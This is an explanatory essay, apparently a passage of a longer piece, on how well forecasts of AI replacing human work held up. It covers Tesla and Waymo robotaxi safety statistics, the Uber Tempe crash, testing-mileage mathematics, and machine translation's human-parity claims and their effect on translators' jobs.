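Before the Austin launch, Musk called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's slower expansion from city to city. The forecast that robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of 2025 rested on this claim. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of that year Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in Austin, all with monitors, and around 130 in the Bay Area with drivers.

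By July 2026 Tesla was describing its expansion very differently. Lars Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, told analysts that regulations varied by place, so "we're expanding city by city" to meet them. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said both the software and operations had "different kinks", which Tesla wanted to fix in a small fleet first.

Regulation is the weaker part of this explanation. Texas had few rules for Tesla to meet, and the company had held test permits in Arizona and Nevada since 2025 without launching in either state. In April, Musk himself blamed the cars. He said they were so cautious that they got stuck, could not handle broken traffic lights, or drove in endless loops around construction sites. A car that stops safely does not add to the crash statistics, but someone has to rescue it and the passenger needs another ride.

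Musk could still be right that the software is general, since one program can run in every city and still need checking in each. But his July 2025 forecast was about where people would be able to take a ride, which depends on the checks as much as on the program.

### Fleet, miles and crashes

Texas requires operators to register their automated vehicles, so the size of Tesla's fleet there is public. Tesla had 42 cars on the state's list in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,556 on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. That was more than Waymo had in the state. The registered cars may not all be in service. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had seen only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Tesla now serves eight cities, all in Texas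 and Florida, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026).

The distance driven without a monitor grew from 380,000 miles in July to 3.1 million by 18 October. More than two-thirds of the October total came from Austin, so there is much less evidence about the other cities. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. If it includes the 2.1 million miles driven with monitors by July, the driverless part is below 8 million. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles.

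Operators must also report crashes to NHTSA. Salkunrakentaja counts 14 Tesla crash reports by mid-January 2026. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* counts 22 by July, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) counts 43 in the autumn. Dividing Tesla's mileage in each period by the number of new reports gives a rough trend in miles per reported crash.

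| Period | New crash reports | Miles driven | Miles per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Mid-January to July 2026 | 8 | 1.7 million | 212,000 |
| July to mid-October 2026 | 21 | At least 2.7 million | At least 130,000 |

The last row counts only miles without a monitor, and the reports and the mileage do not cover exactly the same dates. Even so, the improvement after January is too large to be chance. The apparent decline after July could easily be chance. However, Motorhead, a critic, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that crashes have recently risen faster than miles.

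In February Fortune (2026) repeated an estimate by the news site Electrek that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers. That comparison is unreliable for two opposing reasons. As Boshouwers notes, the monitors had presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have crashed more often. But the crash reports include very minor bumps, which human drivers seldom report. Across the 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour.

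Injuries are a better measure. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's first safety report, which claims no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference, but the roads may explain part of it, because the cars kept mostly to slow streets and stayed off highways, where serious crashes are more likely. Tesla also counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. For pedestrians and cyclists, the zero is very weak evidence, since Tesla expected human drivers to hit only 0.52 of them.

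Musk said in December that he knew of nobody who had been hurt while using the service. A federal report describes a possible exception, though the injury is unconfirmed. In September a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

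Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars, and five of the reported collisions happened after a remote employee had taken control. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot fully check whether the service meets the standard for driverless operation.

### Whether camera-only cars could spread quickly

The best defence of Musk is that he was wrong about when the cars would work but may be right about how fast they will spread once they do. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry expensive laser sensors. Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990 and already builds cars in large numbers. Its Austin service area grew from about 20 square miles to 690 in under 18 months, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million miles, although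 it started when the technology was far less developed.

cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* reports that many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough. Sun, fog and snow can blind them. The safety report does little to settle this, because only 113,000 of its 3.1 million miles were in rain. American rules also generally require a brake pedal, and a manufacturer with an exemption may put at most 2,500 cars without a pedal on the road each year. Tesla has not applied for an exemption, and NHTSA is investigating how the company certified the Cybercab.

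The cars Tesla has already sold will be less able to drive themselves than Musk once suggested. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that cars with an older computer cannot run the unsupervised software, even though their owners paid for Full Self-Driving. Newer cars will at first drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network, in the areas it serves.

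The best support for the defence would be a low rate of injury crashes per million miles with nobody supervising, including miles on highways, in bad weather and in newly opened cities. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at about 2.9. If the robotaxis stayed well below that rate while Tesla opened new cities every month, and if the count included every injury crash no matter who made first contact, Musk would have been right that the approach scales. Tesla is still far from reaching half the US population, which would take roughly 110 areas the size of the Austin area (about 1.56 million residents).

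## Why rare events kept driverless cars back

A few million miles of driving are enough to compare a fleet's rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, because people crash often enough. Deaths are much rarer. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or about one every 92 million miles. A driverless car could therefore complete years of flawless tests and still have a higher death rate than human drivers.

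### How far a car must drive without a failure

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles of testing would be enough. Suppose a car has *F* failures per mile on average. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − *F*, and its chance of completing *n* miles in a row is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is small. To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is below *F*, testers need a run so long that a car failing at rate *F* would have had a chance of only 1 − *C* of completing it. Setting e^(−*Fn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

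*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The car must therefore drive about three times the average distance between failures at the rate it has to beat. For deaths, that is

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that stricter tests would take much longer.

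| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

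By the same formula, Brin's 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention supported 95% confidence only that such events happened less than once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers had one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before releasing them, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The time needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. When NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it put the company's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in just over two and a half years.

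But Waymo drove most of that distance while already operating as a taxi company, so the evidence could not have justified deployment in advance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that allowing cars on the road early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Why progress slows

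The formula gives the distance a car must drive to prove that it is safe. Making it safe is a separate problem, and a simple model helps to explain why that takes so long. In the model, the types of situation a car can meet are ranked from the most common to the rarest, and their frequencies follow a power law: the type at rank *k* occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, where *a* is greater than 1. A few types make up most of the driving, and a very long list of rare ones makes up the rest.

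After *n* miles the car has probably met every type that occurs more often than about once in *n* miles, which means the types up to a rank of roughly *n*^(1/*a*). The types beyond rank *K* have a combined frequency roughly proportional to *K*^(1−*a*). Putting *n*^(1/*a*) in place of *K* gives the chance, on any given mile, of meeting a type the car has never met:

chance of an unseen type ∝ *n*^−(1−1/*a*).

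If *a* is 2, the chance of meeting something new falls with the square root of the distance driven, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many miles. If *a* is 1.5, it takes a thousand times as many, and if *a* is 3, about thirty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after its first million miles of testing a company meets something new every 1,000 miles. With *a* at 2, it would have to drive 100 million miles in total before that happened only every 10,000 miles, and 10 billion before it happened only every 100,000. Early testing therefore makes progress look misleadingly fast, because the common types run out first.

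The right value of *a* for real roads is unclear, partly because it depends on how finely one divides situations into types. The model also leaves out several things that make a developer's task easier:

- Engineers can simulate thousands of variations of a situation that a car has met only once.
- Software can generalise, so a car that steers round a fallen branch may also steer round a mattress.
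- A car that meets something unfamiliar can often slow down or stop, and then an unseen situation costs time instead of causing a crash.

The model also leaves out things that slow progress, such as changes to roads and software updates that break something that used to work. It is best used to explain why the last part of the work is so slow, and forecasting a date from it would be a mistake.

### Karpathy's march of nines

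Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the public version of the ImageNet labelling page, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In 2013 or about 2014 (his accounts differ), a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a half-hour ride on highways and streets around Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. He recalled thinking that "self-driving is imminent" (Electrek, 2025). If the route was 15 miles long, a drive without interventions showed with 95% confidence only that the car failed less than once every five miles on average.

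In October 2025 Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that such demonstrations no longer impress him, and noted that Carnegie Mellon University had shown a self-driving truck in 1986. He called the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. He thought his team at Tesla had added two or three nines in about five years, with more to go.

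The number of nines a taxi needs depends on which failure it has to avoid. Matching the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles would mean one crash in about 105,000 five-mile trips, or five nines. Matching the human death rate would mean one death in about 18 million such trips, or slightly more than seven nines. A car that completes nine trips out of ten without help has one nine, so it is at least four short. At Karpathy's pace, those four would take between seven and ten years, so a forecaster counting from his ride would have expected a driverless service between 2020 and 2023. Waymo opened one in October 2020. The match is partly luck, since Karpathy was estimating another company's pace from memory, but his rule would have given forecasters a better estimate than the demonstration did.

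Under the power law, each tenfold improvement takes many times more miles than the one before. This is consistent with equal work for each nine if a company's mileage grows by a constant factor each year. If *a* is 2, a company whose total mileage grows tenfold every two years would gain a nine every four years.

Patel put the best objection to Karpathy, arguing that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sence, which today's large models already have to a good degree, so putting AI to new uses might be like taking a working car to another city. Karpathy agreed that the newer models are more general but said they still have many gaps. They disagree about how well software generalises, which the power-law model does not include. The best evidence would be a car's record in places where its developers have not tested it.

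### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a lit stretch of road, four lanes wide, in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no pedestrian crossing. An Uber test car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The car's sensors detected her in good time. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed what the software did with the sensor data and published the sequence.

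| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
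| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane like a vehicle.

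The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm. By then, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limit, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

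Uber relied on the safety driver to cover all these weaknesses. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

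The Tempe crash, often cited as an example of the long tail, is only a partial one. Pedestrians commonly cross roads away from crossings, and a developer could have foreseen that without any road testing. The unusual part was the combination of a person on foot, a bicycle at her side, darkness and a driver who was not looking. Uber's earlier testing had given little warning of the crash. Its cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and in 18 months of testing they had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents, in 33 of which another vehicle had hit the test car.

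Uber quickly fixed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, and to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. Such faults are straightforward to fix once engineers know about them, but a company that can find them only on the road has to wait for each one to occur.

### How Waymo made the problem smaller

Waymo could carry passengers without first solving driving in general because it operates only in areas it has already mapped. This rules out many types of situation and lets the cars meet the rest repeatedly. Uber used maps too. Its staff drove each route by hand while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs and buildings. The software later compared what the sensors detected with the map to work out exactly where the car was.

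Extra sensors help with detection. In Tempe the woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, while radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before it. The additional 3.6 seconds were enough to stop the car if the software had used them properly, so extra sensors can give the software more time but can't ensure that it responds correctly. They also make the car more expensive. Karpathy, who is not neutral because he used to run Tesla's programme, said that Waymo's many sensors gave it its early start, but he expects Tesla's cheaper approach to spread further.

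Remote staff handle some of the situations that the software cannot. When the software's confidence is low, the car stops and sends a question, an employee answers it, and the car carries on driving itself. The software then needs to detect when its confidence is low, which is easier than getting every situation right. Karpathy told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he added that he did not know how Waymo's system works.

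The Californian figures suggest that he overstated the point with regard to labour. Waymo's cars there received remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. If each request takes an employee five minutes and the cars average 15 miles per hour, 1,000 miles involves about 4,000 minutes of driving and 25 minutes of help, so one employee could in principle serve about 160 cars. Waymo would need more staff than that for times when many cars need help at once.

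Finally, Waymo expanded in steps, one area at a time, first with safety drivers and then without them. It can also reverse a step, as it did with freeways in 2026. All these measures reduce the number of situations that the software must handle alone, but they also slow expansion. A forecast about driverless cars in general would have had to account for that delay.

### School buses and a power cut

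American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. Michigan Public (2025) reported that one car in Austin passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

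The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the affected software ran from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. This suggests that the August update introduced the fault, a month after Waymo's total passed 100 million miles. The reliability formula assumes that the system stays the same over the whole distance. When a company changes its software every few weeks, miles driven with an old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

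Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of each other, but when thousands of cars run the same software, they all share its faults. When NHTSA opened its investigation after a single school bus incident in Georgia, it reasoned from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had very likely happened before. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents, according to an email the regulator wrote to Waymo that day (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company refused.

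Shared software should also make repairs quick, since one update reaches every car. Waymo completed the update on 17 November and said it made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said the software was updated.

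In one later case, the software worked as its designers intended, but a remote employee made a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a query to an employee in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

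In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the repair. This could be true even if the rate of incidents had dropped sharply, because the faulty software was on the road for about three months and the repaired version for nearly a year. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is consistent with an improvement, although a citation depends on somebody noticing and reporting the car.

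Waymo's comparison with human drivers also has some merit. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week and that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision. It also says human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year before the school district reported reducing the number. But people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do, so the totals alone do not show which is safer.

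A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. When a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Stopping is usually sensible when one car meets something strange, but when a whole fleet stops at the same moment, the cars become a hazard and are all likely to need the remote staff at once.

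### Waymo's crash record

When Waymo announced its school bus recall in December 2025, it claimed that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That would be a reduction of about 92%. The figure is the company's own. Such a comparison divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares that rate with an estimate for human drivers.

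A gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Tesla estimates that human drivers hit 0.52 pedestrians and cyclists in 3.1 million miles, or about 17 in 100 million miles. A twelfth of that is one or two, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never hit so few over that distance.

The choice of human benchmark is a more serious concern. Kalra and Paddock used a national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, while Tesla's estimate for its service areas works out to about 290 injury crashes over the same distance. Different roads and corrections for unreported injuries probably explain much of the difference, but a company that picked the wrong benchmark could make its cars look almost four times better or worse. A fair benchmark has to cover the same kinds of street in the same cities. Kalra and Paddock also note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, so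 a car can be safer than the average driver without being as safe as a sober and attentive one.

Crash counts also need to be read case by case. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out between two queuing cars near a school. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and Land Line reports that she had minor injuries. This counts as an injury crash whether or not a human driver would have stopped in time. Crash counts leave out the Austin cars that passed school buses because they hit nobody, though some of them put children at risk.

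Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. It has driven more than 200 million miles, over which human drivers would be involved in about two deaths at the national rate. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have about an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death.

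## Machine translation and the work of translators

Google's neural translation system reached the public on the day Google announced it, whereas driverless cars needed years of road testing before they could carry passengers alone. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016), published on 27 September 2016, reported that Google Translate was already using the system for all its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day. Seven weeks later Google extended it to translation between English and eight languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese (Eadicicco, 2016, *Why Google’s Translation App Is About to Get Much Better*). These languages accounted for more than 35% of all Google Translate queries, according to Google's *Found in translation*. Businesses could buy access to the same system from the day Google announced the extension.

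### How Google measured the improvement

Google's older software split a sentence into words and short phrases and translated them largely independently. The new network reads the whole sentence, then writes the translation one word at a time, giving most weight to the source words that matter for the next word. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the network reduced translation errors by about 60% compared with the older software.

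This figure came from human ratings rather than a count of errors. For each language pair, Wu and colleagues took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages saw translations by the old system, the new system and a human side by side, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Human | New system | Old system | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
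| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

The reported improvement is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For Chinese to English, that is

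(4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) ≈ 0.60.

The shortfall from a perfect score of 6 fell by only 25%, from 2.306 to 1.737. Either calculation is reasonable, but "60% fewer errors" suggests that a reader would find fewer than half as many mistakes, which can't be determined from the ratings.

The human translators averaged only about 5 out of 6. Wu and colleagues noted that the raters did not always fully understand a sentence out of context. This probably helped the machine, which translated every sentence without context.

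The same researchers found that a better benchmark score does not always mean a better translation. They gave their English-to-French system extra training to raise its BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this training out of the system they tested on Google's own data.

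Le and Schuster wrote that machine translation was "by no means solved" and that their system could still make errors a human translator never would, such as dropping words or mistranslating names.

### Why deployment was quick

Google already had a translation product and people using it. When it later expanded neural translation to more languages, it announced in *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages* that users would get the new translations automatically in the apps, on the website and in search. They did not have to buy or learn anything. Google did need special chips, because neural networks were slow to run, but it could install them in its own data centres without approval from a regulator or a hospital.

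The system also only had to beat the software it replaced. Someone skimming a foreign news story loses little if a word is wrong, and for many users the alternative was no translation at all. Google needed no licence to show a translation on a phone, and no insurer had to cover its mistakes. Of the four claims behind a forecast of replacement, the one about law and workflow was therefore easy to satisfy, and the one about outperforming people did not have to be true for Google to deploy the system.

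Hardly anyone would have paid a translator for most of the 18 million translations a day, so the figure doesn't measure lost work. It does show that demand for translation rises sharply when the price falls to zero. In radiology, extra demand can protect jobs because a doctor still has to sign for each additional scan, but software can meet the extra demand for translation without anyone's involvement.

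### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team made the much stronger claim that its system had reached "human parity" with professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for the human ones.

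The researchers drew their sentences from the 2,001 in the test set of an annual translation contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers had three people judge each item and added deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers. The main result is based on at least 1,827 judgments of each source of translations.

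| Source of the translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| The contest's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public system, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google's public system, October 2017 | 54.1 |

"Human level" could thus have meant 62.1 or 68.5, depending on who did the translating. ImageNet's human error rate also varied with who did the task.

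The definition of parity also favors the machine. A small test can miss a real difference in quality, so parity is easier to reach with a smaller test. Hassan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other samples of sentences, and the human translation scored higher than the best research system on all three, by 0.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant alone, but together they suggest that the human translators were slightly better.

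The winning system combined nine research models, and the system available to Microsoft's customers scored 13 points lower. Hassan and colleagues did not claim their result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. They released their data, and within five months two other groups had checked the claim.

### The re-evaluations

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. The contest's organisers had paid people to translate them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the vocabulary of the originally Chinese half was 13% more varied. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's scores for the originally Chinese sentences alone, the human translation was significantly better, by about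 5 points out of 100. This result damages the parity claim most because it uses the same crowd workers' judgments that the claim was based on.

Toral and colleagues then collected new judgments on 49 news articles, showing each sentence with the ones before and after it. For articles originally written in Chinese, two professional translators rated the human translation well above the machine translation. Three bilingual researchers with no training in translation found a smaller gap that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did. Two professionals are too few to establish how much expertise matters, but it is plausible that untrained judges miss some errors.

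Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the effect of context in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used only articles originally written in Chinese and asked professional translators to choose between the human translation and Microsoft's. Some judged which version conveyed the meaning better, and others judged only which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

| What the translators judged | Chose the human version | Chose the machine's |
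|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the result for the meaning of single sentences could easily be due to chance. In one article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice this inconsistency.

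Microsoft's claim therefore fails for whole articles, but the machine was not far behind. The professionals thought its translation conveyed the meaning of an article better in 37% of all their judgments, ties included. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so the difference in quality was often hard to see. A customer who pays by the word might well accept such a translation at a fraction of the price.

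Läubli and colleagues also noted that the system translated each sentence separately, which suggests that the weakness they found was fixable. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can process a whole article at once.

### What machine learning researchers expected

In May and June 2016, before Google launched its neural translation system, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median forecasts of 2024 for translating languages and 2027 for driving a truck. These are the years by which the combined answers gave AI a 50% chance of success.

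The 42 people who answered the survey's translation question were asked when AI could translate about as well as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages. A chart in the paper suggests a higher standard, describing all the milestones it shows as matching human experts or professionals. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system in less than a year.

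By that wording, the forecast for 2024 very probably came true. Microsoft's 2018 system already scored significantly higher than non-professional crowd workers, though only on Chinese news, and some of the workers barely knew one of the languages. By 2024 language models were translating many kinds of text in most of the widely spoken languages. A strict check would compare them with untrained bilingual people across all of these texts and languages.

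The survey asked when machines could do the whole job of truck driving better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The forecast for 2027, which is still open, is therefore about what will be possible, and would not be proved wrong by itself if trucking companies still employed drivers.

Elon Musk forecast complete autonomy by the end of 2017, and John Zimmer forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021. Both forecasts were far bolder than what most researchers believed. The median respondent who was asked for dates gave driverless trucks a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021. Trucks and taxis are different, but the gap is large, especially since Zimmer was forecasting widespread use, not just feasibility.

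The researchers were also much more cautious about jobs than about tasks. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked others the nearly identical question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the date for a 50% chance moved to 122 years away. Perhaps thinking of particular jobs reminds people of everything a job involves, or perhaps forecasts over such long periods are mostly guesswork. Either way, an insider's forecast can depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

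### Employment and pay

Translation is a clearer case of replacement than radiology or ride-hailing. The number of American translators has fallen markedly in the past five years, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, and their share of American employment is down almost 20% from its peak. Their pay has also fallen relative to that of other workers, whereas radiologists have become more numerous and better paid.

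Translators' share of employment can fall partly because other employment grows. If total employment had risen by 5% since the peak, for instance, a 20% fall in translators' share would mean a 16% fall in their number, which would still be a large loss for an occupation in so short a time.

The best evidence that software caused some of the damage comes from Llanos-Paredes and Frey. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010, and found that translators' employment did worse where more people used the app. Places with many users may differ in other ways, so they also used an instrumental variable, something that affects app use but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and the result held. In their VoxEU column *Lost in translation* (2025), they also report that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign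 language skills in general.

Translators often work for clients in other cities, so when a client switches to software, the job may disappear in a different city. The local comparison therefore probably underestimates the effect.

The study period begins six years before Google's neural system and eight years before Microsoft's parity claim, so software that was plainly worse than a professional was already taking work from translators. The Financial Times explains that inferior tools may not replace specialists immediately but often reduce the demand for new work and its perceived value. Employers had to decide whether the free version was good enough for their purpose.

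It describes the effect of Google Translate as slower growth in translators' employment, and newer AI products as going a step further. Large language models make translators easier to replace. A client can tell a model to keep product names unchanged or to use a formal tone, and may already be paying for the model for other work. But the number of translators began to fall around 2021, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so language models may have sped up the fall but can't have started it. The evidence on cause is also weaker for these years, because the local study was about Google Translate and a national trend can have many causes.

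Translators faced competition from AI well before most office workers. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* recounts that Google first used the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. It quotes Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm adapts video games for foreign markets, comparing the situation to a meme of a man with a noose around his neck.

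### Correcting machine output

Many translators who still have work now correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch, a practice the industry calls post-editing. Post-editing was already common by 2018. Hassan and colleagues bought a post-edited translation for their test, and complained that crowd workers hired to translate often used online software anyway.

Their scores help explain why customers like post-editing. Correcting Google's output closed about nine-tenths of the gap in scores between the raw output and a translation from scratch. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but few customers would pay much extra to eliminate it.

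Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, can lower both employment and pay even though a person still checks every sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator produces 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $250. When post-editing, the same person handles 4,000 words a day at 5 cents a word and earns $200. Customers would have to order 60% more words to keep the same number of translators busy, and each would still earn 20% less a day.

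Post-editing is also more difficult than it looks. Läubli and colleagues cite research showing that errors are harder to spot in neural translations because the text reads so fluently. The mammogram readers who missed cancers that their software had not marked may have had a similar problem. A post-editor who works quickly, one sentence at a time, could easily miss that the translation changes an app's name halfway through an article.

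### Routine, legal, medical and literary translation

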